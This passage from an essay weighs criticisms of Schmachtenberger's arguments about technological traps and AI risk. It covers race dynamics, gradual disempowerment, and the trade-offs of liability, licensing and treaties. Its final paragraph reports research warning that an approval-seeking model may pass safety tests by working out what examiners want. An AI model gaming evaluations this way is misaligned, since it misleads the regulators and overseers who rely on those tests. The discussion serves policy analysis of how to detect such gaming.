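Few AI researchers seem to have criticised Schmachtenberger in print, so the most useful objections come from responses to similar arguments. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards disaster almost without resistance. He says they include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the protests, strikes and changes of mind that could slow or reverse the slide.

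Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and she asks how researchers could tell when negative feedback is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that AI would weaken existing checks. But Jedlička is right that they say little about new checks. He argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to AI they believe is coming, not only from the AI itself. The employees' 2026 call for slower development is a small example of such a reaction.

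The same objection applies to Schmachtenberger's claim that powerful technologies become obligatory. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Schmachtenberger's story of the plough is a reply to this, but the history of leaded petrol shows that people can sometimes abandon a technology after adopting it.

Talking about traps may also help to create them. Jedlička mentions the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that stories about rational competitors can encourage people to act like them. Bateson made the same complaint to Wiener about game theory. If two AI companies would each prefer to slow down as long as the other does, convincing both that a race is inevitable will start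 one. If each would gain by racing whatever the other did, the warning doesn't cause the race, and it may persuade people to demand a law. Schmachtenberger therefore has good reason to describe real traps, but he should be careful about declaring one before anyone has checked the incentives.

Blaming a system can also protect the people who run it. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite Luke Kemp, a co-author, who has argued that a few "agents of doom" create most of the danger as they pursue power and profit. Seventy-eight companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and only a handful of companies lead the race to build AI. Schmachtenberger would say that if those companies' directors resigned, others would take their places under the same incentives. He would probably be right about many of them. But it is much easier to inspect a handful of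 companies than to change a civilization, so it is useful to know which companies they are even if the incentives are to blame.

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort will do the most good, have a different reason for doubt. Nobody can say what spending another million pounds on removing a generator function would achieve, even if removing it sounds extremely important. The philosopher Toby Ord offered them a more exact version of the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines a risk factor as something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe, as a war between great powers might. He measures its importance by how far the total risk would fall without it. If the risk this century were 10%, but 8% in a world where such a war was impossible, the threat of war would account for 2 percentage points.

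Schmachtenberger could object that nobody knows these figures, and that insisting on them favours small projects with easily counted results, which is a real danger. But without at least a rough estimate, he can't show that working on rivalry in general would do more good than making every supplier check orders for dangerous DNA. Some people in the metacrisis circle also doubt large-scale change. According to *Metacrisis*, Rowson agrees with the writer Meg Wheatley that people can't change whole systems in the way they keep saying they must.

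### Liability, licensing or a treaty

A government worried about AI could make developers pay for any harm they cause, require a licence to train or release a powerful model, or negotiate a treaty under which every country imposes similar rules. Schmachtenberger's account of rivalry gives lawmakers reason to distrust voluntary promises and to ask who could gain by evading a rule. His third attractor gives them reason to ask what a licensing office might do with its power. His arguments leave out the details needed to answer these questions.

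Suppose a company can spend $50 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The tests would prevent $100 million of damage on average, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would run them. A company worth only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so the tests would save it $20 million on average, and it would skip them. Liability alone wouldn't persuade this company to run the tests, even if it had no competitors. A regulator could require the tests as a condition of a licence, or make the company buy insurance for the full $10 billion.

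Liability is even less suited to gradual disempowerment. If ten thousand employers each replace a few clerks with AI, no court can decide which of them caused people to lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and requiring people to oversee critical decisions. They call such measures stopgaps, because companies and countries will have strong reasons to avoid them, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

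Kasirzadeh proposes a different remedy for each type of risk. For a decisive catastrophe, she wants international controls on the most advanced systems, like those on nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, she wants many regulators, each watching one part of society and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks at once. Her proposals are more useful to a legislator than the general advice to think about the whole, though she doesn't say what level of harm should prompt the regulators to act.

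A treaty is worth the effort when a national rule would only move the danger abroad. A few countries could enforce a treaty by tracking specialised chips, but only if nobody can build the AI models people fear on much smaller computers. Technical research is needed to find out whether anyone can.

Licensing depends on the quality of the tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks its grader's approval may score well on safety tests by working out what the examiners want. A regulator who only watched its behaviour could license it by mistake. To use their method, inspectors would need permission to retrain copies of the model, and access to versions from earlier in its training to see whether the problem was growing. A licensing law could require developers to provide both.
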